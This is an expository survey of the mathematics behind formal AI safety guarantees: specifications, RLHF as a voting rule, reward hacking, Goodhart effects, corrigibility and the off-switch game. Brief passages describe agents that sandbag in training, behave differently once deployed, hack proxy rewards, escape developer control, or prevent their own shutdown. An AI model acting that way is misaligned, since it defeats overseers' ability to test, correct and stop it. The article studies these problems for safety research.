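# The mathematics needed for confident guarantees about advanced AI

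## What a guarantee about an AI system contains

A guarantee about an AI system is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, the system meets an exact specification of what its builders want it to do, or never to do. Developers today judge safety mostly by testing. Tests cover the situations that the testers thought of, so some researchers want firmer grounds for confidence before anyone builds or releases a much more capable system. *Computational Complexity Theory*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), opens with the claim that high-assurance alignment, meaning strong grounds to believe that an AI system does what people intend, will require formal guarantees as well as observation. As of late 2026, nobody has proved a broad safety property of a large AI system. Part of the mathematics needed for such a proof does not exist yet, and the rest is spread across logic,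 probability, game theory, learning theory and complexity theory.

Most theorems of this sort have the form: under assumptions A, with probability at least 1 − ε, system S in world-model M satisfies specification φ. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, explains goals and beliefs using a pizza-delivery drone. The same drone, with some invented figures, can illustrate each letter.

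- S is the system: the control software that turns camera images and position readings into motor commands.
- M is the world-model, a mathematical description of how the environment behaves and responds to actions. For the drone it holds a street map, a distribution of wind speeds and an account of how the craft moves when a motor speeds up.
- φ (phi) is the specification. "Deliver safely" will not do. "Never descend below 20 metres over a public road, and put the box down within two metres of the address" is closer, because anyone with a record of the flight could check it.
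- ε (epsilon) is the failure probability that the theorem allows, say one in a million per flight.
- A collects everything else that the proof takes for granted: the motors work, the position readings err by at most a metre, nobody has tampered with the software. The claim that M fits the real streets and the real wind belongs in A too, and is usually the most doubtful item there.

The guarantee limits the chance of failure per flight, so a company that makes a million independent flights a year could still face a 63% chance of at least one failure that year, since 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 is about 0.63.

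The probability has an exact meaning once someone has fixed S and M. Levine writes τ for a trajectory, a complete record of hidden states z, observations x and actions a over N steps, and gives its probability as

Q(τ) = p(z₁) · ∏ₜ p(xₜ | zₜ) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · ∏ₜ T(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ).

Here p gives the chance of each starting state and of each observation in a given state, T gives the chance of each next state after an action, and π gives the chance that the software picks action aₜ after the history hₜ. The theorem is that the sum of Q over all trajectories that violate φ is at most ε. Every factor except π comes from the world-model. If the map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, Levine's drone sets the pizza down in traffic, even if the proof about the drone in that map is flawless.

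A specification can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Levine imagines an AI tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians and gives a computer-checkable formal proof with each answer. The tool returns a correct proof, but of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind.

### Agents, policies and training

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes and acts in pursuit of a goal. The drone is an agent, and so is a language model that browses the web and runs code for a user. An agent's policy, written π in the formula, is the rule, possibly random, that gives its next action based on what it has observed so far.

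Bayes's rule is the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the drone's software starts at 99% for "garden below" and 1% for "road below". The camera then reports a hard flat surface, as it does for 80% of roads and 20% of gardens. The probability of a road rises to 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.198), or about 3.9%.

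A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for preferred outcomes, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. If a delivery in the garden has utility +1, a landing on a road −50 and flying home 0, the expected utility of landing is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 before the camera's report and about 0.96 − 1.94 = −0.98 after it. An agent that maximises expected utility would therefore have landed before the report but flies home after it.

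Engineers could write that policy by hand, but the policy of a modern AI system comes from training a neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, sometimes trillions of them. It consists of layers, and a typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Gradient descent then repeatedly makes small changes to the weights w in the direction that lowers the loss L: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the size of the step. For a language model, the loss measures how improbable the network rated the word or word fragment that actually came next in a text. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train agents, adjusts a policy to increase a numerical reward.

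S is then an enormous array of numbers, and the agent may rely on a world-model that, as Levine notes, was learned in training rather than designed by an engineer. A theorem can be about the finished array or about the training process that produces it.

### Kinds of guarantee

A worst-case guarantee holds for every case in a stated set. For example, a drone might be guaranteed to stay clear of roads in any wind below 12 metres per second, from any starting point in the city. An average-case guarantee holds over a probability distribution, such as for all but one in a million flights drawn from last year's conditions. The two differ most when someone else can choose the case. A prankster who learns that the drone misreads one rare pattern of road markings can cause the one-in-a-million failure at will by painting that pattern.

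UK AISI's *Learning Theory* gives debate as a current example. Debate is a family of training methods in which AI systems argue over a claim so that a weaker judge can reach the right answer. For one version, researchers have shown that a property such as honesty holds in a 1 − ε fraction of cases. Continuing to train on fresh data gives only an average-case bound on regret (how far a policy falls short of the best policy in some comparison class). Single errors remain possible under both guarantees. Such errors may be tolerable in a chatbot, but UK AISI is also concerned with automated AI research, where a single error could let a model copy itself out of its developer's control.

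*Theory*, a catalogue of research agendas, describes asymptotic guarantees as proofs that a safety process with enough resources (human data quality, training time, network capacity) will in the limit meet some specification. For example, a theorem might state that the error in the drone's map tends to zero as survey flights continue forever, but it would give no figure for the error on the ten-thousandth flight. Debate has the same weakness when a proof concerns an equilibrium of the game between the AI systems. UK AISI points out that the safety properties then hold only if training has converged sufficiently, and asks whether learning theory could detect when it has.

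Computational guarantees hold only against adversaries with limited computing power. Suppose the drone is guaranteed to obey only commands with the operator's digital signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power could forge the signature by trying every key, so the guarantee covers only attackers whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length ("polynomial time"). It also depends on an unproved conjecture that some mathematical problem is hard. Cryptographers have relied on such conjectures for decades. Several of these labels can apply to one theorem, which might cover every input, in the limit of long training, against any polynomial-time opponent.

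Turning test results into a bound on a system's failure rate takes statistics and further assumptions. If a drone completes n independent flights without failure, a failure rate above roughly 3/n is implausible at the usual 95% level. To support a claimed rate of one in a million, its maker therefore needs about three million flights without failure, all in the conditions in which the drone will later be used. AI agents can make that last condition hard to meet. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists agents that withhold capabilities during training to avoid unwanted updates, and agents that learn to behave differently in deployment. Three million clean runs of such an agent may be little evidence of how it will behave outside the test. Tests can also mislead for simpler reasons. Levine's imaginary inequality prover passes on held-out examples because they reuse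 the same forms and substitutions as its training examples.

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs have long written them for regulators. A theorem can be part of a safety case, along with test results and engineering judgement, but the case must also justify the theorem's assumptions that the map is current, that φ captures what people mean by harm, and that the software running in flight is the same software the proof covers.

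### When the model may be wrong

A small calculation shows how much hangs on those assumptions. Suppose a proof bounds the chance of serious harm at one in a million, given the world-model, and suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The proof gives no information about that 1%, so a strict bound has to treat harm there as certain:

Pr(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001.

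The overall bound is about 1%, ten thousand times the one-in-a-million figure in the theorem. A proof a thousand times stronger, at one in a billion, would lower the overall bound only from 0.010001 to 0.010000001, while halving the doubt about the model would roughly halve the bound.

The 1% is an upper limit, since a modelling error may do no harm. If a wrong model led to harm only one time in ten, the total would fall to about 0.1%, but the "one in ten" would need evidence from outside the proof, just as the 1% did. A long list of assumptions can raise the bound, because their failure probabilities can add up. Ten assumptions with a 0.1% chance of failure each bring it back to about 1%.

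The one-in-a-million figure is therefore useful only when doubt about the assumptions is similarly small. Engineers may come close to that for a lift or a heart pump, but it is hard to see what evidence would justify such confidence in a model of a whole city.

A guarantee depends less on a single model if its proof covers every world-model in a broad set. The proof then assumes only that the truth lies somewhere in that set, but the bound is weaker or the drone has to fly more cautiously. Engineers can also watch for departures from the model while the system runs. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto, covers such runtime monitoring in the same week as formal verification. A monitor that detected nine in ten of the flights on which the model was wrong, and landed the drone safely each time, would cut the 1% to about 0.1%. The other option is to improve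 the models, and the British research funder ARIA has a programme for that.

### Published lists of the mathematics needed

Several groups have written down what mathematics they think the field lacks. In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published an influential early list, the technical agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Its largest group of problems concerned reliable agents: how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should choose when standard decision theory leads to bad choices, what probability it should give to a mathematical statement it has not yet worked out, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. A second group concerned systems that tolerate their designers' mistakes and let operators correct them (corrigibility), and a third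 concerned how a system could learn what people value.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to solve such problems with unlimited computing power before anyone tried to solve them efficiently. Their precedent was chess, where Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a machine with unlimited computation could play perfectly, and Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later.

*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, traces much of that list to one difficulty: an agent is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world, and made of pieces that may come to pursue their own aims.

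The later lists come from a government, a mathematician and a computer scientist. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the project's two goals: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. Levine's survey, from September 2026, is organised by mathematical field and lists open problems at the end of each. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania in autumn 2026, leans towards economics. The table sorts the main entries by the part of a guarantee they would supply.

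| Part of a guarantee | MIRI agenda, 2014 | *Embedded Agency*, 2018 | UK AISI, Alignment Project | Levine, 2026 | Roth, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Value learning, corrigibility | Robust delegation | Preference learning | None: left to ethics, economics and politics | Social choice, preference optimisation |
| World-model | Realistic world-models | Embedded world-models | Computable priors | Probability and causality | Calibrated prediction |
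| How agents reason and choose | Decision theory, logical uncertainty, trust in successors | Decision theory, robust delegation | Economic theory and game theory | Logic and game theory | Off-switch game, competition between AI systems |
| What training produces | None | Subsystem alignment | Learning theory | Geometry of learning, algebra of learned features | None |
| Proof or check | None | None | Complexity theory of oversight | Tests on a network's internals | Debate, interactive verification |

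All five lists cover world-models or prediction, and also how agents choose, usually when other agents or a human overseer are involved. Fewer lists share the other topics. Only Roth has a heading for combining many people's conflicting preferences into one objective. Levine's survey is the only one with a section on algebra and representation theory as tools for reading what a network has learned. Only UK AISI lists complexity theory as a separate field, though Roth's unit on debate draws on it. Both MIRI lists include the question of how an agent could trust its own successor, but the three later lists do not. Research on that question continues under the name "tiling agents", and *Theory* counts four papers on it.

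The main change over the twelve years is in the fourth row. Soares and Fallenstein wrote about agents that somebody would design, and gave the theory of training no heading of its own. Two of Levine's four fields now deal with what training produces in a network. Researchers still dispute whether the older, more abstract questions must be answered before AI can be made safe.

If one of these lists omits a topic, that is weak evidence that its compilers think the topic unimportant. UK AISI deliberately focused *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* on areas it thinks the field underrates, and a course has limited time. It is still odd that none of the five has a section devoted to formal verification of trained networks, the most literal reading of "prove that the system is safe". The Toronto course covers it in part of one week.

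## Stating what it means for things to go well

The delivery drone's φ, a minimum height and a landing distance, is easy to state exactly, and engineers have formal logics for writing such rules about behaviour over time. "The system's effects on people are good" has no such exact form. Someone has to turn it into a set of permitted outcomes, or a function that scores outcomes, before anything can be proved about it. That choice matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of ARIA's programme, expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and their surrounding assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. The programme's open challenges include how to elicit and combine the preferences of the people a specification affects.

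### Combining many people's preferences

Suppose a system already knows what each person prefers (inferring that from behaviour is a hard problem of its own). Three people rank three possible answers from a chatbot:

- Person 1: A, then B, then C
- Person 2: B, then C, then A
- Person 3: C, then A, then B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle and no best answer, a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. Arrow considered every rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one and imposed five conditions. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), they are:

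- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, then x ranks above y collectively.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.

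Arrow's theorem is that with more than two alternatives and a finite group of people, no rule meets all five.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, contains a rule of this kind. Labellers compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward function r so that the modelled chance that a labeller prefers y to y′ is exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))), the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high reward. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, recall a known result that the best-fitting rewards rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer.

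The Borda count meets every condition except independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose three labellers rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two. Including C in the training comparisons therefore changes the answer the chatbot learns to give from A to B, even though no labeller ranked C first.

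So developers can still train on feedback from many people, but Arrow's theorem means they have to give up one of its conditions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) identifies independence as the one to weaken if the aim is to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. RLHF already weakens independence, though often nobody has chosen this deliberately. In practice, RLHF also doesn't match Borda exactly. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* points out that developers may oversample some kinds of answer, such as long or controversial ones, which changes the implicit voting rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison.

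Cycles are a separate difficulty. If majorities prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a reward function cannot represent those preferences, because it gives each answer a single number. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward function can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They also showed that under a standard random model of rankings, with at least three labellers, the chance of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of possible answers grows. Real preferences are less random, and a cycle among answers that everyone dislikes would do little harm. But under the same model, the chance that some answer beats every other by majority also tends to zero, falling roughly as 1/√n with three labellers and n answers.

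In the three-person cycle above, each answer gets three Borda points. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that chance variation in training would then give one answer a slightly higher reward, and the chatbot would settle on it. An alternative is to drop the reward function and train two models against each other, training each to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, each model gives each answer in the cycle a third of the time.

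Trained reward functions can fail even the Pareto condition, which requires ranking A above B when every voter prefers A. Hollender and Kraiczy study voters whose preferences are linear in some numerical representation of the answers, where a "voter" may also be a written principle such as harmlessness. Earlier work had shown that the best-fitting linear reward can violate the condition. Disagreement between voters keeps the fitted rewards from growing large, so fitting comparisons that are common or between very different answers can leave a close pair ranked wrongly. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure persists for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, it disappears for linear rewards if the differences between compared answers have equal lengths and point equally in all directions, which suggests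 that choosing the data better could fix the problem.

Arrow's framework leaves out how strongly anyone prefers A to B. John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 puts strength back by considering lotteries, such as a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B. It assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the collective ranking has the same form, and that the collective ranking is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. The collective utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

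W(x) = c + w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

The proof uses linear algebra. Expected utility is linear in the lottery's probabilities, so person i is indifferent between two lotteries exactly when uᵢ · d = 0, where d is the difference between their probability vectors. By assumption, W · d = 0 whenever all the uᵢ · d are zero, and a linear function that is zero wherever several others are all zero is a linear combination of them. A further condition on unanimous preferences makes the weights positive.

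*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the theorem to justify training on a reward that adds up users' utilities. This can give a different result from voting. If an answer is worth +1 to each of two users and −5 to a third, it wins a vote, but its total utility is −3 with equal weights. A data set of pairwise choices records the two-to-one vote but not how strongly the third user objects. To recover that information, a developer needs a further assumption, for example that people choose more consistently when they care more.

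Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights either. Doubling one person's utility numbers and halving that person's weight leaves W unchanged, so equal treatment requires some way to compare utilities between people. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes a related "standard objection" that the theorem may not support utilitarianism unless the utility numbers measure well-being.

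It also fails when people assign different probabilities to the same events, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes. Suppose Ana wants a law to pass, Ben wants it to fail, and it now has a 50% chance of passing. Ana thinks a publicity campaign would raise that chance to 90%, while Ben thinks it would lower it to 10%. Both favour the campaign, but no single probability of the law passing would make the campaign good for both. People hold very different beliefs about what advanced AI will do, so assuming that they share the same probabilities is a serious limitation.

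### Optimising an imperfect measure

Suppose the builders have settled on a true reward R₁ but can write down or learn only an approximation R₂, the proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the pair hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards. A switch from π′ to π then looks like an improvement on the proxy but makes things worse.

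Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, hacking is impossible when the robot follows a fixed plan but possible when it can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while one that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

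The main theorem generalises this. Over the set of all stochastic policies, if neither reward is constant across policies and the pair is unhackable, then both rewards rank all policies identically. The only safe proxies are therefore those that give every policy the same value, which are useless, and those that rank every policy correctly. This is because J(π) is the sum of R(s, a) · F(s, a) over states s and actions a, where F counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, so J is linear in F. The stochastic policies produce a region of possible F in which one can move a little in any direction. Unless two non-constant linear functions are positive multiples of each other (up to a constant), some direction raises one and lowers the other.

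The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Limiting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not help, because those sets still contain such a region. Limiting it to a finite set of policies can help. Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies then exist, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the statement by requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, any reward that distinguishes them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

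Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking, because training may never find the policy that exposes the flaw. But they also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

How much true value a proxy delivers depends on its errors. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Suppose a developer scores many candidate policies and keeps one with a high score S = V + E, where V is its true value and E is the measurement error, and suppose V and E are independent standard normal variables. Given the total, neither part has a better claim to it than the other, so each has the same expected value and

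E[V | S = s] = s/2.

A score of 4 brings an expected true value of only 2, but the developer can still raise the expected true value by pushing for higher scores.

The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. For example, E could follow the Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + e²)) at error e, while V stays normal. A score of 20 could then come from V = 0 and E = 20, or from V = 2 and E = 18. An error of 18 is only 1.23 times as likely as an error of 20, but a true value of 0 is 7.4 times as likely as a true value of 2. A very high score therefore most likely comes from an ordinary policy with a very large error. The expected true value is about 0.10 at a score of 20 and about 0.02 at a score of 100, compared with 10 and 50 under normal errors. Beyond some point, selecting for higher scores loses nearly all the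 true value that moderate selection gained.

If the true value has the heavy tail and the error does not, the result reverses, and a very high score is almost all true value. Test data provide little evidence about which case applies, because they contain few extreme scores. The calculation also assumes that V and E are independent. Policies with higher true value are then more likely to exceed any score threshold, so the selected policies have at least average true value in expectation. Their expected true value can fall below average only if the errors depend on true value, as when a policy earns its score by deceiving the people who rate it.

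### Accepting correction

If builders cannot count on getting the specification right, they will want to be able to stop the system and change it. Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky (2015) gave five criteria for a "corrigible" agent, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates them. Such an agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, does not press the button itself or cause others to press it, builds only successors that also respect shutdown, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

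The 2015 paper examined a remedy called utility indifference. The agent has a normal utility U_N and, if someone presses the button, a utility U_S for shutting down plus a compensation θ. Designers set θ to the expected U_N without a press minus the expected U_S after one. If the chance of a press is p, the expected utility of an action is

(1 − p) · E[U_N | no press] + p · (E[U_S | press] + θ) = E[U_N | no press].

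The agent has no incentive to influence the button, but it also plans as if nobody will ever press it. If maintaining the button takes any resources, the agent lets it break, and it has no reason to give its successors a button.

Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorems show that the difficulty extends beyond this one construction. In Thornley's model, an agent can press the button, leave it alone or prevent others from pressing it, and the choice affects only the chance of shutdown. The first theorem assumes that the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available, its preferences are transitive, and it does not care about manipulating the button as such. If the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself. The other theorems concern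 agents that will sacrifice something to manipulate the button, and show that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

These results apply to agents that have a preference one way or the other. Thornley proposes training agents that lack preferences between being shut down earlier and later, which means giving up the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the first theorem supports the stronger claim that the difficulty would be catastrophic.

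In the off-switch game, a press also tells the agent something about the value of its plans. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot whose only aim is to maximise a human's utility but which is unsure how much a certain action is worth to the human. Call that worth U. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. Both players receive the same pay-off:

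| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets the robot proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the human | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot gives a 70% chance to U = 1 and a 30% chance to U = −2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. A rational human who knows U would stop the action only if U = −2, so waiting for the human has an expected value of 0.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

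The robot's incentive to defer shrinks if the human makes mistakes or the robot becomes more certain. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 0.7 − 1.3q, and the robot defers as long as q is below about 46%. If the robot is 99% sure that U = 1, it defers only if q is below about 2%. A robot that is completely certain defers only to a human who never errs. The original paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot with too much doubt keeps asking and is of little use, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes. Nayebi cites a later version of the game in which giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait.

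The theorem also depends on the robot's prior. A robot that wrongly rules out U < 0 expects to gain nothing by waiting, however harmful its plan is. Instead of specifying a utility function, designers must therefore specify a good prior over utility functions and a model of how human choices reflect them. This is progress if a broad prior is easier to get right than an exact goal, but the theorem provides no evidence either way.

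Nayebi makes deference a goal in itself, whatever the robot believes about U. The motivation is a proof that no single reward can satisfy all five criteria in every environment of a class that includes an off action, a way to tamper with rewards, and catastrophes that the reward does not penalise. Nayebi's agent instead maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, which are, in descending order of weight, for waiting for approval, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

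With weights of 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and task utility between −1 and 1, waiting earns +10 and acting without approval earns −10, a difference of 20. The other four utilities together can shift the total by at most 5 + 8 + 3 + 2 = 18, so the agent waits. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes this idea to its limit by ranking a shutdown instruction above any amount of task utility. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) proved that a safety layer makes utility maximisers corrigible in what he calls non-hostile universes.

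With exact utilities, Nayebi's one-step theorem is close to true by construction, since waiting carries the biggest reward. The harder case is a neural network that has learned the five utilities from data. For this case, Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to the errors in the learned utilities and in the agent's planning. With the weights above and perfect planning, an error of at most 0.001 in the total would limit that chance to about 0.6% at best. The abstract mentions mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorems require the error to stay within the bound in every possible history, which no standard test of a learned reward can establish.

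The version for many steps covers only agents that value reward one step ahead at less than a tenth of reward now, which rules out most long tasks. It requires certain safety margins to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor (how much the agent values reward one step later relative to reward now) and B is at least the sum of the first four weights. One of those margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the theorem's other conditions make B more than 4.5 times that weight. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/9, and γ below 0.1.

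### Proved results and unsettled definitions

Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems and the calculation for normal and heavy-tailed errors are settled mathematics. The results on hackable proxies, the off-switch game and Thornley's button also follow from their assumptions. Researchers still disagree about whether some of the definitions capture what people care about.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues too restrictive and proposes another. The newer definition starts from a reference policy on whose behaviour the proxy correlates with the true reward. A proxy is hacked only if optimising it gives less true reward than the reference policy does. In the example of the robot whose proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, a reference policy that cleans each room with probability one half earns 1.5 in true reward on average, while the best policy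 on the proxy earns at least 2. This is not hacking under the newer definition, although the proxy is hackable under the older one if the robot may act at random. The newer definition is closer to what a developer worries about, but whether a proxy counts as hacked then depends on the choice of reference policy.

Corrigibility also has several definitions. Besides the five criteria from 2015, Nayebi discusses a rival definition by Carey and Everitt that also requires the human to switch the agent off whenever the available evidence favours doing so. This requirement matters because corrigibility alone does not ensure good results. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet all the one-step criteria and still do harm on average, and that an agent that violates them can do good on average.

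There is not even a short list of competing definitions of "goes well". Harsanyi's theorem comes closest to giving a formula, but it leaves open whose utilities to sum, how to weight them, and whose probabilities to use.

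## Defining agents, goals and beliefs

The theorems on corrigibility and the off-switch game concern an agent's preferences and its beliefs about a human's utility. Applying them to a trained network requires definitions of preference and belief that an observer could check. Levine compares two formal models of an agent, one from economics and one from theoretical neuroscience. Both start from the world-model and policy that together give the probability Q(τ) of each trajectory.

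### Utility maximisers and active predictors

In the standard economic model, an agent's belief is a probability distribution over hidden states, which the agent updates by Bayes's rule, and its goal is a utility function u(τ) over trajectories τ. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility. No real agent can do this exactly in a large world, because Bayes's rule requires summing over every possible hidden state and planning requires searching over every possible future.

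The neuroscientists' picture, active inference, treats the agent as a predictor with a restricted set of possible beliefs. After an observation x, it adopts the belief q with the lowest variational free energy:

F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) − log p(x).

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the exact Bayesian answer p(z | x) and is zero only if the two are equal. The second term is the surprise of the observation, which is large if the agent had thought x improbable. The surprise does not depend on q, so minimising F picks the available belief closest to the Bayesian answer.

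A goal in this picture is also a probability distribution, g, which gives high probability to the observations the agent is trying to bring about. The agent prefers policies with a low value of

Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ).

The first sum is the expected surprise measured against the goal, and the second is the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden states from its observations. Levine's example is a creature whose g is concentrated near a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is surprising relative to g, so the creature puts on a coat.

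The formula u(τ) = Σₜ log g(xₜ) translates between the pictures, because it makes the first sum equal to minus the expected utility. For example, the delivery drone had utility +1 for landing in a garden, 0 for flying home and −50 for landing on a road. If each outcome is a single final observation, exponentiating these utilities and rescaling the results to sum to one gives g values of about 0.73, 0.27 and 5 × 10⁻²³, respectively.

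The match is incomplete. A utility maximiser values information only as a means to better decisions, while an active predictor also values it directly. Doubling every utility would leave the maximiser's choices unchanged, but it would raise g for the garden to 88%, and the active predictor would give information less weight relative to the goal. Also, g covers only observations, whereas u(τ) can depend on the objects themselves. A drone whose goal is a camera image of a box on a doorstep could achieve it with a photograph held up to the lens.

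### Whether competent agents must have a utility function

The classical argument for utility functions is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Like Harsanyi's theorem, it concerns preferences between lotteries, here over a finite set of outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
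- Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which it prefers.

If all four hold, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected u. The function is unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. The proof gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. The utility of any other outcome is then the chance p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. For the drone, flying home is as good as a 50/51 chance of the garden and a 1/51 chance of the road, so flying home has a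 utility of about 0.98 on the new scale.

The theorem doesn't show that any agent satisfies the axioms. The usual argument that agents will satisfy them is that those that don't can be exploited. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap around the cycle and end with what it started with, three pennies poorer. Levine suggests that competition may therefore select for agents that behave like utility maximisers. This argument assumes that somebody offers the trades and that the agent fails to see where they lead. It also requires a limit on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome can be a whole history, the agent that paid to go around the cycle was maximising a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that history and 0 to every other.

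Completeness is harder to defend than transitivity. Robert Aumann studied utility theory without it in 1962, and Thornley's proposal for agents that accept shutdown depends on giving it up. Suppose an agent prefers A with a small bonus (call it A+) to plain A, but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with something worse than it started with. The agent can avoid being exploited in this way by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already given up. Its choices then depend on its past, which some decision theorists think is irrational.

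Defenders of completeness can reply that such an agent may still miss gains. Suppose it has two utility functions and prefers a change only if it raises both. It will receive one of two offers, with equal chances: the first is worth +2 on one function and −1 on the other, and the second is the reverse. If it accepts only offers it prefers, it will refuse either one and get nothing. A plan to accept whichever offer comes is worth +0.5 on average on both functions, so the agent should prefer that plan in advance. In general, if the agent can randomise, any policy that no other policy beats on both functions maximises some weighted sum of the two. An agent that plans well will then behave as if its preferences were complete.

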